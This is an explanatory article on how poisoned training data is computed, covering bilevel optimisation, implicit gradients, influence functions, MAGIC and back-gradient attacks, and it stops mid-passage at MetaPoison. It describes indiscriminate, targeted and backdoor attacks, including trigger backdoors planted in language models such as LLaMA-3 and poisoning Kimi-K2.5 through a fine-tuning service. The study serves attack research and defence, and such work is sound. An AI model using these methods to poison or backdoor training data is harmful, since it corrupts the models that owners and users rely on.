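# How poisoned training data is computed: gradient, influence-function and generative methods, and the defences against them

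## What is data poisoning, and why is good poison expensive to compute?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds examples to the training set or alters existing ones, then waits for the model's owner to train on the result.

*Training data* are examples, usually pairs of an input and the right answer, such as a photograph with the label "ship" or a question with a good reply. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. A simple image classifier has a few thousand of them, and a large language model can have a trillion or more. The *loss* measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones, and training looks for parameters that make it small. To do this, a training program computes the *gradient*, a list of the slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter, on a batch of examples. It then shifts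 every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Each example therefore contributes to many small changes in the parameters. A *poisoned point* is a training example that an attacker has added or altered so that its contributions change the trained model in the way the attacker wants.

Data poisoning alters the data a model is trained on. In the better-known *evasion attack*, the attacker leaves training alone and alters the input to a finished model, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign so that a classifier misreads it. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes poisoning from attacks that tamper directly with a model's parameters. A poisoner can't change the finished model's inputs or directly edit its parameters. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives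 the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. The attacker wants it to pass one particular bag and can modify only a small part of the training images. The poisoned system does well on its validation tests and works normally until it is shown that bag.

Some poison takes no computation. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from the users it talked to. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), describes an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes in which the attacker fills messages labelled as spam with words from ordinary emails, so that ordinary emails start to look like spam to the filter. Neither example requires more than a rough idea of how the model learns. Poison takes much more computation if it has to work with few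 examples or go unnoticed by a person checking the data.

### Goals, budget and knowledge

An *indiscriminate attack* aims to raise the model's error everywhere. A *targeted attack* aims to change the model's output on chosen inputs and leave the rest of its behaviour intact. A *backdoor attack* teaches the model to give the attacker's answer only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a small patch in an image or a phrase in a text. On a classifier of road signs, indiscriminate poison would make it confuse stop signs with speed limit signs in general, targeted poison would make it misread one particular stop sign, and a backdoor would make it misread any stop sign bearing the trigger. The backdoor attacker needs access to both the training data and the later input, but does not have to know in advance which input it will be. Targeted and backdoor attacks are usually measured by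 their *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted.

Those three goals cover most of the literature, but *Truth Serum* (2022) uses poison to make a model leak other people's private training data. According to the OECD's summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, sorts attackers' goals into violations of availability, integrity and privacy. Indiscriminate attacks violate availability, targeted and backdoor attacks violate integrity, and the attack in *Truth Serum* violates privacy.

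The attacker may also have to give the poisoned points labels that a human checker would accept. This is called a *clean-label attack*, and it relies on changes to the images that are too slight to alter what they show. A *label-flip attack* instead changes only the labels. In their clean-label attack, Geiping and colleagues let each pixel value move by no more than a small fixed limit, 8 or 16 in their experiments.

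The *poison budget* is the number or share of training examples that the attacker may add or alter. Cinà and colleagues count anything up to 10% of the training set as small, which is generous. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) used a budget of 3% on smaller image sets. The share alone can mislead, because an attack may weaken as the training set grows. Lu and colleagues found this with two older attacks when they kept the share at 3% and enlarged the training set. An attack's success on a thousand images is therefore poor evidence that it would work on sixty thousand.

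A *white-box* attacker knows the training data, the model and its parameters. Attackers rarely know this much, but assuming they do shows the defender the worst case. A *black-box* attacker usually collects similar data, trains a *surrogate model* to stand in for the victim's, and computes poison against it, hoping the poison will also work on the victim's model. Some black-box attackers instead query the real model and adjust. Geiping and colleagues consider an attacker in between, who knows the victim's architecture but not the random numbers from which its training starts. Even this attacker needs a surrogate, because the victim's parameters don't exist yet when the poison is released.

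### The bilevel problem

In 2012 Battista Biggio and colleagues computed poison for support vector machines, simple classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary. They treated the task as what mathematicians call a *bilevel problem*, an optimisation problem with a second one inside it. For an indiscriminate attack it reads:

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; L\big(V, \theta^*(P)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(D \cup P, \theta)$$

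Here $D$ is the clean training data, $P$ the set of poisoned points, $\mathcal{C}$ the collection of all sets that the budget and other constraints allow, $V$ a separate set of clean validation examples, and $\theta$ the parameters. In the outer problem, on the left, the attacker picks the allowed poison that makes the loss on clean examples highest after the victim has trained on clean data and poison together. The inner problem, on the right, is retraining the model on that combined data. In a targeted attack, the inner problem stays the same, but the attacker's outer problem is to minimise the loss on the chosen input with the wrong label attached. For a backdoor, the chosen inputs are ones that carry the trigger.

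Researchers still study this formula. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses it as a test problem for faster solvers, and *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) reformulates it for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Goldblum and colleagues regard the other methods in their survey as heuristics for solving it.

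What makes it awkward is that the poison does not appear in the outer loss at all, except through $\theta^*$. Lu and colleagues point out that an attacker who simply differentiates the validation loss with respect to the poison gets zero. The chain rule gives the real answer:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial P} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta^*} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial P}$$

The first factor is an ordinary gradient, which any machine-learning library computes in a moment. The second is the change in the fully trained model per small change in the poison, and nearly all of the cost is there. (An influence function, a first-order estimate of how a small change to one training example changes the trained model, is one way to approximate it.)

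### Counting the retrainings

Suppose the attacker measures that second factor directly instead of calculating it. They take one poisoned image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, brighten its first pixel slightly, retrain the model, and record the validation loss. Then they restore the pixel and repeat with the next. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so this takes 784 retrainings, plus one for reference. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, has 3,072 values, so it takes 3,072 retrainings plus the reference. The attacker then knows only the direction in which to move one image by one small step.

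A whole attack needs far more retraining, because it updates many images over many steps. Lu and colleagues trained on 42,000 MNIST images, and a poison set 3% of that size would contain 1,260 images. Updating all of them once would require 1,260 × 784 = 987,840 retrainings, or 686 days of computing at one minute each. MetaPoison, a 2020 attack on deep networks, uses 60 steps, which would take more than a century at this rate.

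The measurements might also be of little use, because training is noisy. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) tested poison for language models while doubling the amount of clean data around it. The attack success rate was 0% without random batches, but on the same data it reached 71% in some runs with them. Variation that large would probably hide the effect of making one pixel slightly brighter.

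Trying every option is impractical even when the attacker only chooses among the examples without changing them. Muhamed and colleagues considered an attacker who poisons nine examples from a pool of 900. There are about 10²¹ ways to pick the nine, and testing each choice requires a fine-tuning run, a further round of training on an existing model. Cinà and colleagues note that picking the best labels to flip is also NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the data grow.

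Researchers therefore look for approximations, which need far less computation but still a lot of it. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison takes about 8,900 epochs, or passes through the training data. That is equivalent to training nearly 90 models for 100 epochs each, the number Lu and colleagues used. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), the attacker still restarts and retrains the model after every update to the poison, but moves a whole batch of points at once to spread the computation across them.

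### Four kinds of efficiency

Papers in this field often call their attacks efficient, which can mean that an attack takes little computing time per poisoned point, needs few poisoned points, requires the attacker to know little, or is hard for a data filter to detect. A method often does better on one of these measures by doing worse on another.

Attackers who know little about the target model can make up for it with more computation. MetaPoison computes its poison against 24 models at once so that the poison will also work on a model the attacker has never seen. Muhamed and colleagues attacked Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter language model, through a fine-tuning service that gives no access to the model's internals. Two poisoned examples were enough for a 72% success rate, but finding them took 200 fine-tuning runs.

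Making poison harder to notice can also make an attack less practical or less damaging. Two of the clean-label indiscriminate attacks in the survey by Cinà and colleagues change each image very little but compensate by changing a large part of the training set, which few attackers could do in practice. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) concerns models that predict what an agent's actions will lead to. The attacker chooses how far the poisoned model may drift from the clean one, and a tighter limit reduces the damage. A fixed patch used as a backdoor trigger needs no optimisation but is easier to spot.

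These trade-offs don't always hold. The gradient matching method of Geiping and colleagues alters training points so that their gradient points the same way as the gradient of the attacker's goal. It takes far less compute than MetaPoison and succeeds more often. Still, calling a method efficient is not very informative without saying which of the four it saves and what happens to the other three.

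### The baseline

Any optimised attack has to beat a baseline that needs no optimisation. For an indiscriminate attack, the baseline is random mislabelled points. For a targeted attack, it is the target image itself, inserted into the training set with the wrong label. This works well, but a check of the labels would catch it. For a backdoor attack, it is a random choice of examples to carry the trigger.

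Lu and colleagues compared indiscriminate attacks on MNIST, using poison equal to 3% of the training set. The table gives the accuracy lost to each attack, in percentage points, and the hours of computing it took. Back-gradient is a 2017 attack that works backwards through some of the training steps.

| Model | Accuracy without poison | Label flips | Back-gradient | Attack by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
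| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 (0 h) | 2.53 (27 h) | 2.79 (1.1 h) |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 (0 h) | 0.37 (239 h) | 1.50 (15 h) |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 (0 h) | 0.09 (2,153 h) | 1.11 (75 h) |

On logistic regression, label flipping, which needs no optimisation, does more than half the damage of the best attack. It does almost nothing to the neural networks, where what little damage there is comes from optimised attacks. Back-gradient ran for three months against the convolutional network and lowered its accuracy by 0.09 points. The newer attack did better on CIFAR-10, where it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, by 5.54 points in 162 hours on eight graphics processors. Label flipping lowered it by 0.16 points.

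Solving the bilevel problem doesn't guarantee better poison. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) poisoned linear classifiers with a rule of thumb that places poison where examples of one class are densest and gives it the label of another. To make 75 poisoned points for a classifier of frogs and ships, a bilevel attack took 16,851 seconds and the rule took about nine, with comparable damage. The rule also doesn't require the victim's model or training set. The training sets had a few hundred images, with a fifth of the data poisoned, so the result provides little evidence about large networks.

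When an attacker plants a backdoor in a language model using randomly chosen examples, success depends on which examples are drawn and how many sets the attacker tries. Muhamed and colleagues varied only which examples carried the trigger in three attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model LLaMA-3, and success ranged from 3% to 80%. The average random set reached 24%, but an attacker with enough computing time can try many sets and keep the best, which averaged 56% after 1,500 tries. The strongest method that scores examples one at a time also averaged 56% with 1,500 runs, so it did much better than the average random set but no better than a random search of the same size. A program that learned from earlier runs which sets of examples work well together reached 77%.

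## How does an attacker compute what one training point does to the model?

An attacker who changes one pixel at a time and retrains after each change needs 784 retrainings to learn how a single MNIST image affects the model. Calculus gives the same information from one trained model, as long as training has reached a minimum of the loss. At a minimum, the gradient of the training loss is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(D \cup P, \theta^*(P)\big) = 0$$

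If the attacker moves a poisoned point slightly, this gradient is no longer zero at the old parameters, and retraining has to shift the parameters by just enough to cancel it again. Differentiating the condition with respect to the poison $P$ gives the size of that shift:

$$H\,\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial P} + \frac{\partial}{\partial P}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = 0 \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial P} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial P}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

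Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. The last factor is a *mixed derivative*, which measures how the training gradient changes as the poison changes and the parameters stay fixed. The parameters are like a ball resting at the bottom of a bowl. The mixed derivative is a push on the ball and the Hessian is how sharply the bowl curves, so the same push moves the ball further in a shallower bowl. Researchers call the result an *implicit gradient* because the equation defines $\theta^*$ only implicitly, as the point where the training gradient is zero.

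The attacker wants to know what happens to the validation loss, so they put this into the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial P} = -\,\nabla_\theta L(V, \theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial P}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

The attacker avoids most of the computation by first multiplying the validation gradient by the inverse Hessian, which means solving one system of linear equations. The solution is a vector with one entry per model parameter, and the attacker can reuse it for every pixel of every poisoned image. For 1,260 poisoned MNIST images, solving that one system replaces 987,840 retrainings, one for each pixel. The attacker still has to retrain once after each step, because the formula applies only to the model they have just trained.

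### A worked example

Suppose the victim fits a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, by least squares. The two clean points, (1, 1) and (2, 2), lie on the line with slope 1. The attacker adds a third point with $y = -1$ and chooses its $x$ to make the slope $\theta$ as low as possible.

Least squares minimises half the sum of the squared errors. The gradient of that loss is $\theta(5 + x^2) - (5 - x)$, and setting it to zero gives

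$$\theta^*(x) = \frac{5 - x}{5 + x^2}$$

At $x = 1$ the fitted slope $\theta$ is 4/6, or 0.667. To compute the implicit gradient, the attacker needs the Hessian, which is $5 + x^2 = 6$, and the mixed derivative, which is $2\theta x + 1 = 2.333$. The slope therefore changes at a rate of −2.333/6 = −0.389 per unit of $x$.

This predicts a slope of 0.278 at $x = 2$, where retraining gives 0.333. The prediction is decent for a fairly large step, but it gets worse quickly. At $x = 10.5$ it gives −3.03, while the true slope is −0.048, the lowest the attacker can reach. A distant point has a lot of weight in the fit, but the line that would pass through it has a slope of $-1/x$, which is nearly flat, so moving the point past 10.5 brings the slope back up towards zero. An attacker who uses implicit gradients therefore takes small steps and recalculates after each one.

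### One poisoned point against a support vector machine

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) applied this reasoning to support vector machines. Training one gives every training point a weight between zero and a fixed maximum. Points comfortably on the right side of the boundary get a weight of zero, and the boundary would be the same without them. Points that violate the margin around the boundary get the maximum. Only points exactly on the margin have weights in between, and only these weights adjust smoothly when the attacker moves the poison. The matrix to invert is therefore small, with about one row per margin point.

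The calculation holds only while no training point moves from one of these groups to another, so Biggio and colleagues took many tiny steps of fixed length. They started from a copy of a real image with its label flipped. At each step they computed the implicit gradient, moved the image slightly in the direction that raised the validation loss, and updated the existing classifier instead of retraining it from scratch. They stopped when the loss no longer rose. The starting image had to be far enough from the boundary of the class whose label it now carried, because if its weight fell to zero, it no longer affected the classifier and the attack stalled.

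They tested the attack on pairs of MNIST digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0) with 100 training images. In the runs they show, a single optimised point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run starts with an ordinary label flip, and the optimisation that follows raised the error much more than the flip did.

These are large effects for one image, although one image in a hundred is 1% of the training set. When the researchers added more poisoned points and averaged over random training sets, the error kept growing but varied widely between runs. The attacker also controlled the label and knew the training data. The changes to the image were visible. For example, the bottom of a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened until it looked more like a 1.

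### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, arrived at the same mathematics through statistics. Statisticians had used influence functions since the 1970s to find which observations a fitted model depended on, mostly with small datasets. In one paper that Koh and Liang cite, the dataset had 24 observations and the model had ten parameters.

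The idea is to give one training example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the average training loss and ask how the trained parameters respond. If $\ell$ is the loss on a single example and $H$ is now the Hessian of the average loss, the answer is

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta^*)$$

Removing one of $n$ training examples changes its weight by $-1/n$, which shifts the parameters by roughly $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta^*)$. The dot product of this shift and the gradient of the loss on a test example estimates the change in that loss.

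Upweighting helps identify which examples matter, but a poisoner usually wants to know how to alter an example. Koh and Liang estimate the effect of an alteration by moving weight from the original example to the altered version, which gives the difference between their influences. The alteration doesn't have to be small, so the method also covers a flipped label or a replaced word, although Koh and Liang did not test such attacks. For a tiny change to an image's pixels, the difference becomes the implicit gradient. Koh and Liang say their attack is mathematically equivalent to the one by Biggio and colleagues.

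The inverse Hessian can change whether a training point appears helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell 1s from 7s and examined which training images affected its output on a test image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help and every image of a 1 appeared to hurt. With it, many of the 7s appeared harmful, including one that the model treated as very different from the test image. Examples that the model fits badly also have more influence, because their gradients are larger.

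The estimate can go badly wrong even in a simple model if one point dominates the fit. In the three-point example, removing the poison brings the slope back to 1, whether the poison is at $x = 1$ or $x = 10$. The influence function predicts a slope of 0.944 in the first case and 0.002 in the second. With the poison at $x = 10$, the Hessian is 105, and the poison contributes 100 of that. Removing it therefore removes nearly all the curvature of the loss, but the formula treats the curvature as fixed. A defender who ranked the three points by estimated influence would put the poison only slightly ahead of the clean point (2, 2), although the poison's real effect is about 25 times as large.

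### Avoiding the inverse

A model with ten million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁴ entries, which would take up 400 terabytes at four bytes each. The number of operations needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Storing and inverting the matrix are both infeasible, but the attacker needs only the vector $s = H^{-1}v$, where $v$ is the gradient of the loss on the target.

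The tool for this is the *Hessian-vector product* $Hv$, the rate at which the gradient changes when the parameters move in the direction $v$. One could approximate it from the difference between the gradients at two nearby points. An exact method from 1994 takes about as much computation as a gradient and never forms the Hessian $H$ itself.

Koh and Liang used two methods to compute $H^{-1}v$ from products with $H$. One, the *conjugate gradient* method, looks for the vector $t$ that minimises $\frac{1}{2}t^\top H t - v^\top t$, and the minimum is at $t = H^{-1}v$. Each iteration takes one Hessian-vector product over the entire training set. An exact answer can take as many iterations as the model has parameters, but a good approximation usually takes far fewer.

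The *stochastic* method uses a series instead. It starts with $s_0 = v$ and repeats

$$s_{j} = v + (I - H)\,s_{j-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. With a single parameter, $H = 0.5$ and $v = 1$, this gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2, which is $1/0.5$. The saving comes from replacing the full Hessian at each step with the Hessian of one randomly chosen training example. That adds noise, so Koh and Liang ran the procedure several times and averaged. The series also converges only if the Hessian is small enough, and they scaled the loss down where necessary.

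On a simple MNIST classifier with 55,000 training images, ten runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate estimates while using fewer Hessian-vector products than there were images. A single run was enough to identify the most influential images. Once the attacker has $s$, scoring each training example takes one gradient and one multiplication.

To check the estimates, Koh and Liang removed examples one at a time and retrained the model. For the simple classifier, the predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. They also tried a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged. Its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, meaning the loss curved downwards in some directions, so they added a constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible, which is called *damping*. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 for the 100 most influential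 examples.

### Dogs and fish

Koh and Liang then used influence functions to build poisoned training data. They took Inception v3, an image network already trained on other pictures, and trained only its top layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. The classifier got 591 of 600 test images right, and they attacked each of those 591 separately, with a fresh training set each time.

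For each target, Koh and Liang picked a training image and used the influence function to adjust its pixels in the direction that would raise the loss on the target. They repeated this for 100 steps, retraining the model's top layer after each one. They kept the change small enough that the image stayed identical when its pixel values were rounded to the usual 8 bits. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the classification of 57% of the 591 targets, altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. They also targeted 30 photographs of Koh's dog together, and one altered training image flipped the classification of 16 of them.

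The design favours the attacker in a few ways. Retraining only the top layer of a network is the same as fitting a logistic regression to fixed features. The loss then has a single minimum and the influence formula works as intended, so the 57% is not evidence about a victim who trains the entire network. The limit on pixel changes makes the poison invisible, but saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit file would presumably round the poison away. Although the pixels barely changed, the poisoned images moved about as far in the top layer's input features as a typical image lies from the centre of its class. Koh and Liang point out that a defender could look for poison in those features. They also expected the attack to get harder with more training data, since it works by making the model overfit in directions where the data vary little.

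### Do the estimates hold in deep networks?

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the Hessian is positive definite there, meaning the loss curves upwards in every direction. Deep networks rarely meet either condition. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how much this matters by removing training examples, retraining briefly from the existing parameters, and comparing the actual changes in test loss with the estimates. Their main measure was the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they have the same order and 0 when they have no relation.

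The first network tested was small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. It had one hidden layer of five units and classified irises from four measurements. The correlation was 0.97 when training included *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer of a similar network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The stochastic approximation did only slightly worse than the exact inverse, so computing the inverse more accurately would not have fixed the problem on this dataset.

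On MNIST, with weight decay and the test image that had the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 for a small convolutional network but only 0.22 for ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.36 for ResNet-50 but 0.63 for VGG13, another deep image network, and VGG13's correlation was higher without weight decay. On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried.

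The ImageNet results also exposed a problem with checking the estimates against retraining. Removing one photograph out of 1.2 million should change almost nothing, but when the researchers trained for two more passes with nothing removed, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change that size could swamp the effect of a single photograph, so a low correlation may partly reflect noise in the retraining results. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues thought the cause of the fragility remained unclear, so in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) they also re-examined how researchers validate the estimates.

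Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. First, an influence function describes a model that continues from its present parameters, while retraining often starts from random ones. Second, damping keeps the estimate close to the present parameters. Third, most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of extra training. The last two parts are errors from the straight-line approximation and the linear solver. The first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch in every network they tested.

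Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates are good answers to a different question. They call the quantity being estimated the *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF. If the trained parameters are $\theta^s$, it is the solution of

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \epsilon\,\ell(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

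The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on each training example, the second rewards a higher loss on the example $z$ being removed, and the third penalises moving away from the current parameters. The PBRF is therefore the current model made worse on $z$ with as little other change as possible.

On MNIST, they compared influence estimates with this quantity and with both kinds of retraining, using 20 randomly chosen training examples per network. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

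| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from existing parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Twenty examples is a small sample, but the pattern is clear. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding mislabelled examples and for poisoning. This seems right for mislabelled examples, since the search only needs a useful ranking. A poisoner is in a worse position if the victim trains from scratch, because the relevant correlations are then those in the first column of the table, which are close to zero. But these were ordinary examples with tiny effects. Poison is supposed to have a large effect, and the attacker can check it by retraining a surrogate.

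### Cheaper estimates for larger models

Solving a new linear system for every test example takes a lot of compute, and language models have far too many parameters for the older methods. One widely used alternative is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats each layer separately and approximates the layer's part of the Hessian by combining two small matrices, one from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. The two small matrices have two million in total, and inverting them is enough to invert the combination.

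Roger Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to estimate the PBRF for large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues report in *Under the Influence* (2026) that fitting the two matrices takes one pass over the training data and the eigenvalue correction takes another. They left out the correction because it didn't clearly improve their results. In their tests on small language models, the examples that influence functions ranked highest were relevant on average, but often didn't contain the fact or grammatical pattern in question.

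*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) samples many slightly different sets of parameters around the trained model and measures how the losses on different examples vary together, which avoids inverting the Hessian. The reported accuracy matches that of the best classical influence functions, and the method scales better to large models.

Approximations that save compute can still predict the results of retraining poorly. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) tested EK-FAC and TRAK, which compresses each example's gradient with random projections. They removed random sets containing 1% of the training data, retrained, and checked whether each method ranked the resulting losses correctly. On CIFAR-10, existing methods reached a correlation of only 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, they did no better than guessing. The test was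 strict because it required a prediction for one training run with its random numbers fixed, whereas these methods are designed to predict the average over many runs.

### Differentiating through the training run

MAGIC, a method proposed by Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the exact influence function for a training run without assuming that the model reached a minimum or inverting a Hessian. Training is a long chain of small updates, each of which computes new parameters from the current ones and a batch of examples, so the chain rule applies to the whole run. MAGIC starts from the finished model's loss on a test example and works backwards through the updates. At each update, it computes how much each example in the batch contributed to that loss, then carries the loss's sensitivity to the parameters back to the previous update. An example's influence is the sum of its contributions across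 the run.

Going backwards through training requires the parameters from every step, and storing them all would take too much memory. For a run of $T$ steps, MAGIC keeps only about $\log T$ states in memory and recomputes the rest as needed, which takes about $T + T\log T$ steps of computation.

On the same test, MAGIC reached 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. Running it for one test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for the CIFAR-10 network. Ilyas and Engstrom found EK-FAC and TRAK 20 to 100 times slower for a single test example, so MAGIC is the fastest of the three for an attacker with one target. With many test examples, MAGIC becomes the slowest, because it needs a new backward pass for each one, while the other two take little extra time.

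MAGIC works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight never causes a large change in the result. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to adjust them.

The exact derivative also still gives a linear prediction, and its accuracy fell as the researchers removed more data, up to 20%. It predicts the effect of a group of examples by adding up the predictions for its members. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that a group's real effect needn't equal this sum, so these estimates miss any interaction between its members. This may be one reason why, when Muhamed and colleagues chose poison for a language model, learning which examples worked well together beat scoring them one by one.

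Long training runs are a more serious obstacle. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over the full 30,518 steps of the smaller model's training, the sensitivities grew by about 0.4–0.5% per step until they overflowed, and 44.7% of the scores were unusable. Capping the sensitivities kept the scores finite but inaccurate, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs. Over 100-step windows of the larger model's training, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99. This kind of calculation is therefore much easier to use against a victim who fine-tunes a model briefly than against one who trains from scratch.

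Lee and colleagues also repeated training on the same data with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser. The ranking of individual pieces of text in one run was almost unrelated to the ranking in another, with correlations no higher than 0.09. Only broad patterns carried over, such as the strong effects of worked examples and simple sums. An attacker doesn't know the victim's seed, so they may learn little about which single example matters most to the victim, even from an exact calculation on their own surrogate. The study used ordinary text, though, and an attacker who optimises the content of a poisoned point may get an effect that survives a change of seed. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging over several seeds to predict typical behaviour, which requires a separate calculation for each one. MetaPoison's 24 surrogate models add computation in a similar way.

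## How is poison computed for deep networks?

The implicit gradient is accurate only if training has reached a minimum. A victim who trains every layer of a deep network usually stops well before reaching one, either because the validation accuracy is good enough or because the computing budget runs out.

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, explain that an accurate implicit gradient requires training the surrogate to high precision and retraining it after every update to the poison. This takes too much computation for a deep network. The loss of a deep network also has many minima. The implicit gradient describes how one of them shifts when the poison changes, but the victim's training may end near another. The attacker can avoid inverting the Hessian, but each update still takes many Hessian-vector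 products.

Since 2017, researchers have dealt with these problems by leaving out more and more of the calculation. They first stopped requiring the model to reach a minimum of the training loss, then left out most of the training run, and then stopped retraining the model.

### Reversing a short training run

Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced the minimum with the result of a fixed number of training steps. If the surrogate trains for $T$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$, each step is

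$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(D \cup P, \theta_t)$$

and the attacker can apply the chain rule backwards through the steps, as in MAGIC. They start with $a = \nabla_\theta L(V, \theta_T)$, the gradient of the validation loss at the end of training, and make two updates at each step:

$$g \leftarrow g - \eta\, a^\top \frac{\partial}{\partial P}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \qquad\text{and}\qquad a \leftarrow (I - \eta H)\,a$$

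The first adds the step's contribution to $g$, which becomes the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the poison. The second carries $a$ back to the previous step. Both take about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

If the Hessian stayed the same throughout, the result would be the implicit gradient with $H^{-1}$ replaced by

$$\eta\left[I + (I - \eta H) + (I - \eta H)^2 + \dots + (I - \eta H)^{T-1}\right]$$

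This is essentially the series that Koh and Liang used to approximate the inverse, cut off after $T$ terms. Sixty steps recover 95% of the inverse in a direction where $\eta H$ is 0.05, but only 6% in a nearly flat direction where it is 0.001. A short run therefore misses most of the effect in directions where the model learns slowly.

To recover earlier parameters without storing them, Muñoz-González and colleagues run gradient descent in reverse, adding back the gradient that each step subtracted. The result is approximate because the original step used the gradient at the old parameters, and the attacker has only the new ones. For example, with a single parameter $\theta$, a loss of $\theta^2/2$ and a step size of 0.1, a training step moves the parameter from 1 to 0.9, and the reversed step returns it to 0.99. After 60 steps forwards and 60 back, it ends at 0.55 instead of 1. Engstrom,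 Ilyas and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that even simple training algorithms can't be reversed exactly, and that reversing them causes numerical precision problems.

Back-gradient optimisation worked on small models. On a spam dataset with 100 training emails, poison making up 15% of the data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% and the error of a network with ten hidden units to 25%. Muñoz-González and colleagues also attacked a convolutional network with over 450,000 parameters, trained on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. Ten poisoned images had no significant effect on it, but raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3% under the same conditions. Ten images is a small amount of poison, but the method also did almost no damage to a convolutional network in the larger test by Lu and colleagues.

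### Two steps on 24 models

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, cut the training run to two steps. Their attack is targeted and clean-label. Call the target image $x_t$, the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$ and the loss on that pair $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$. From a surrogate's current parameters $\theta_0$, the attacker computes

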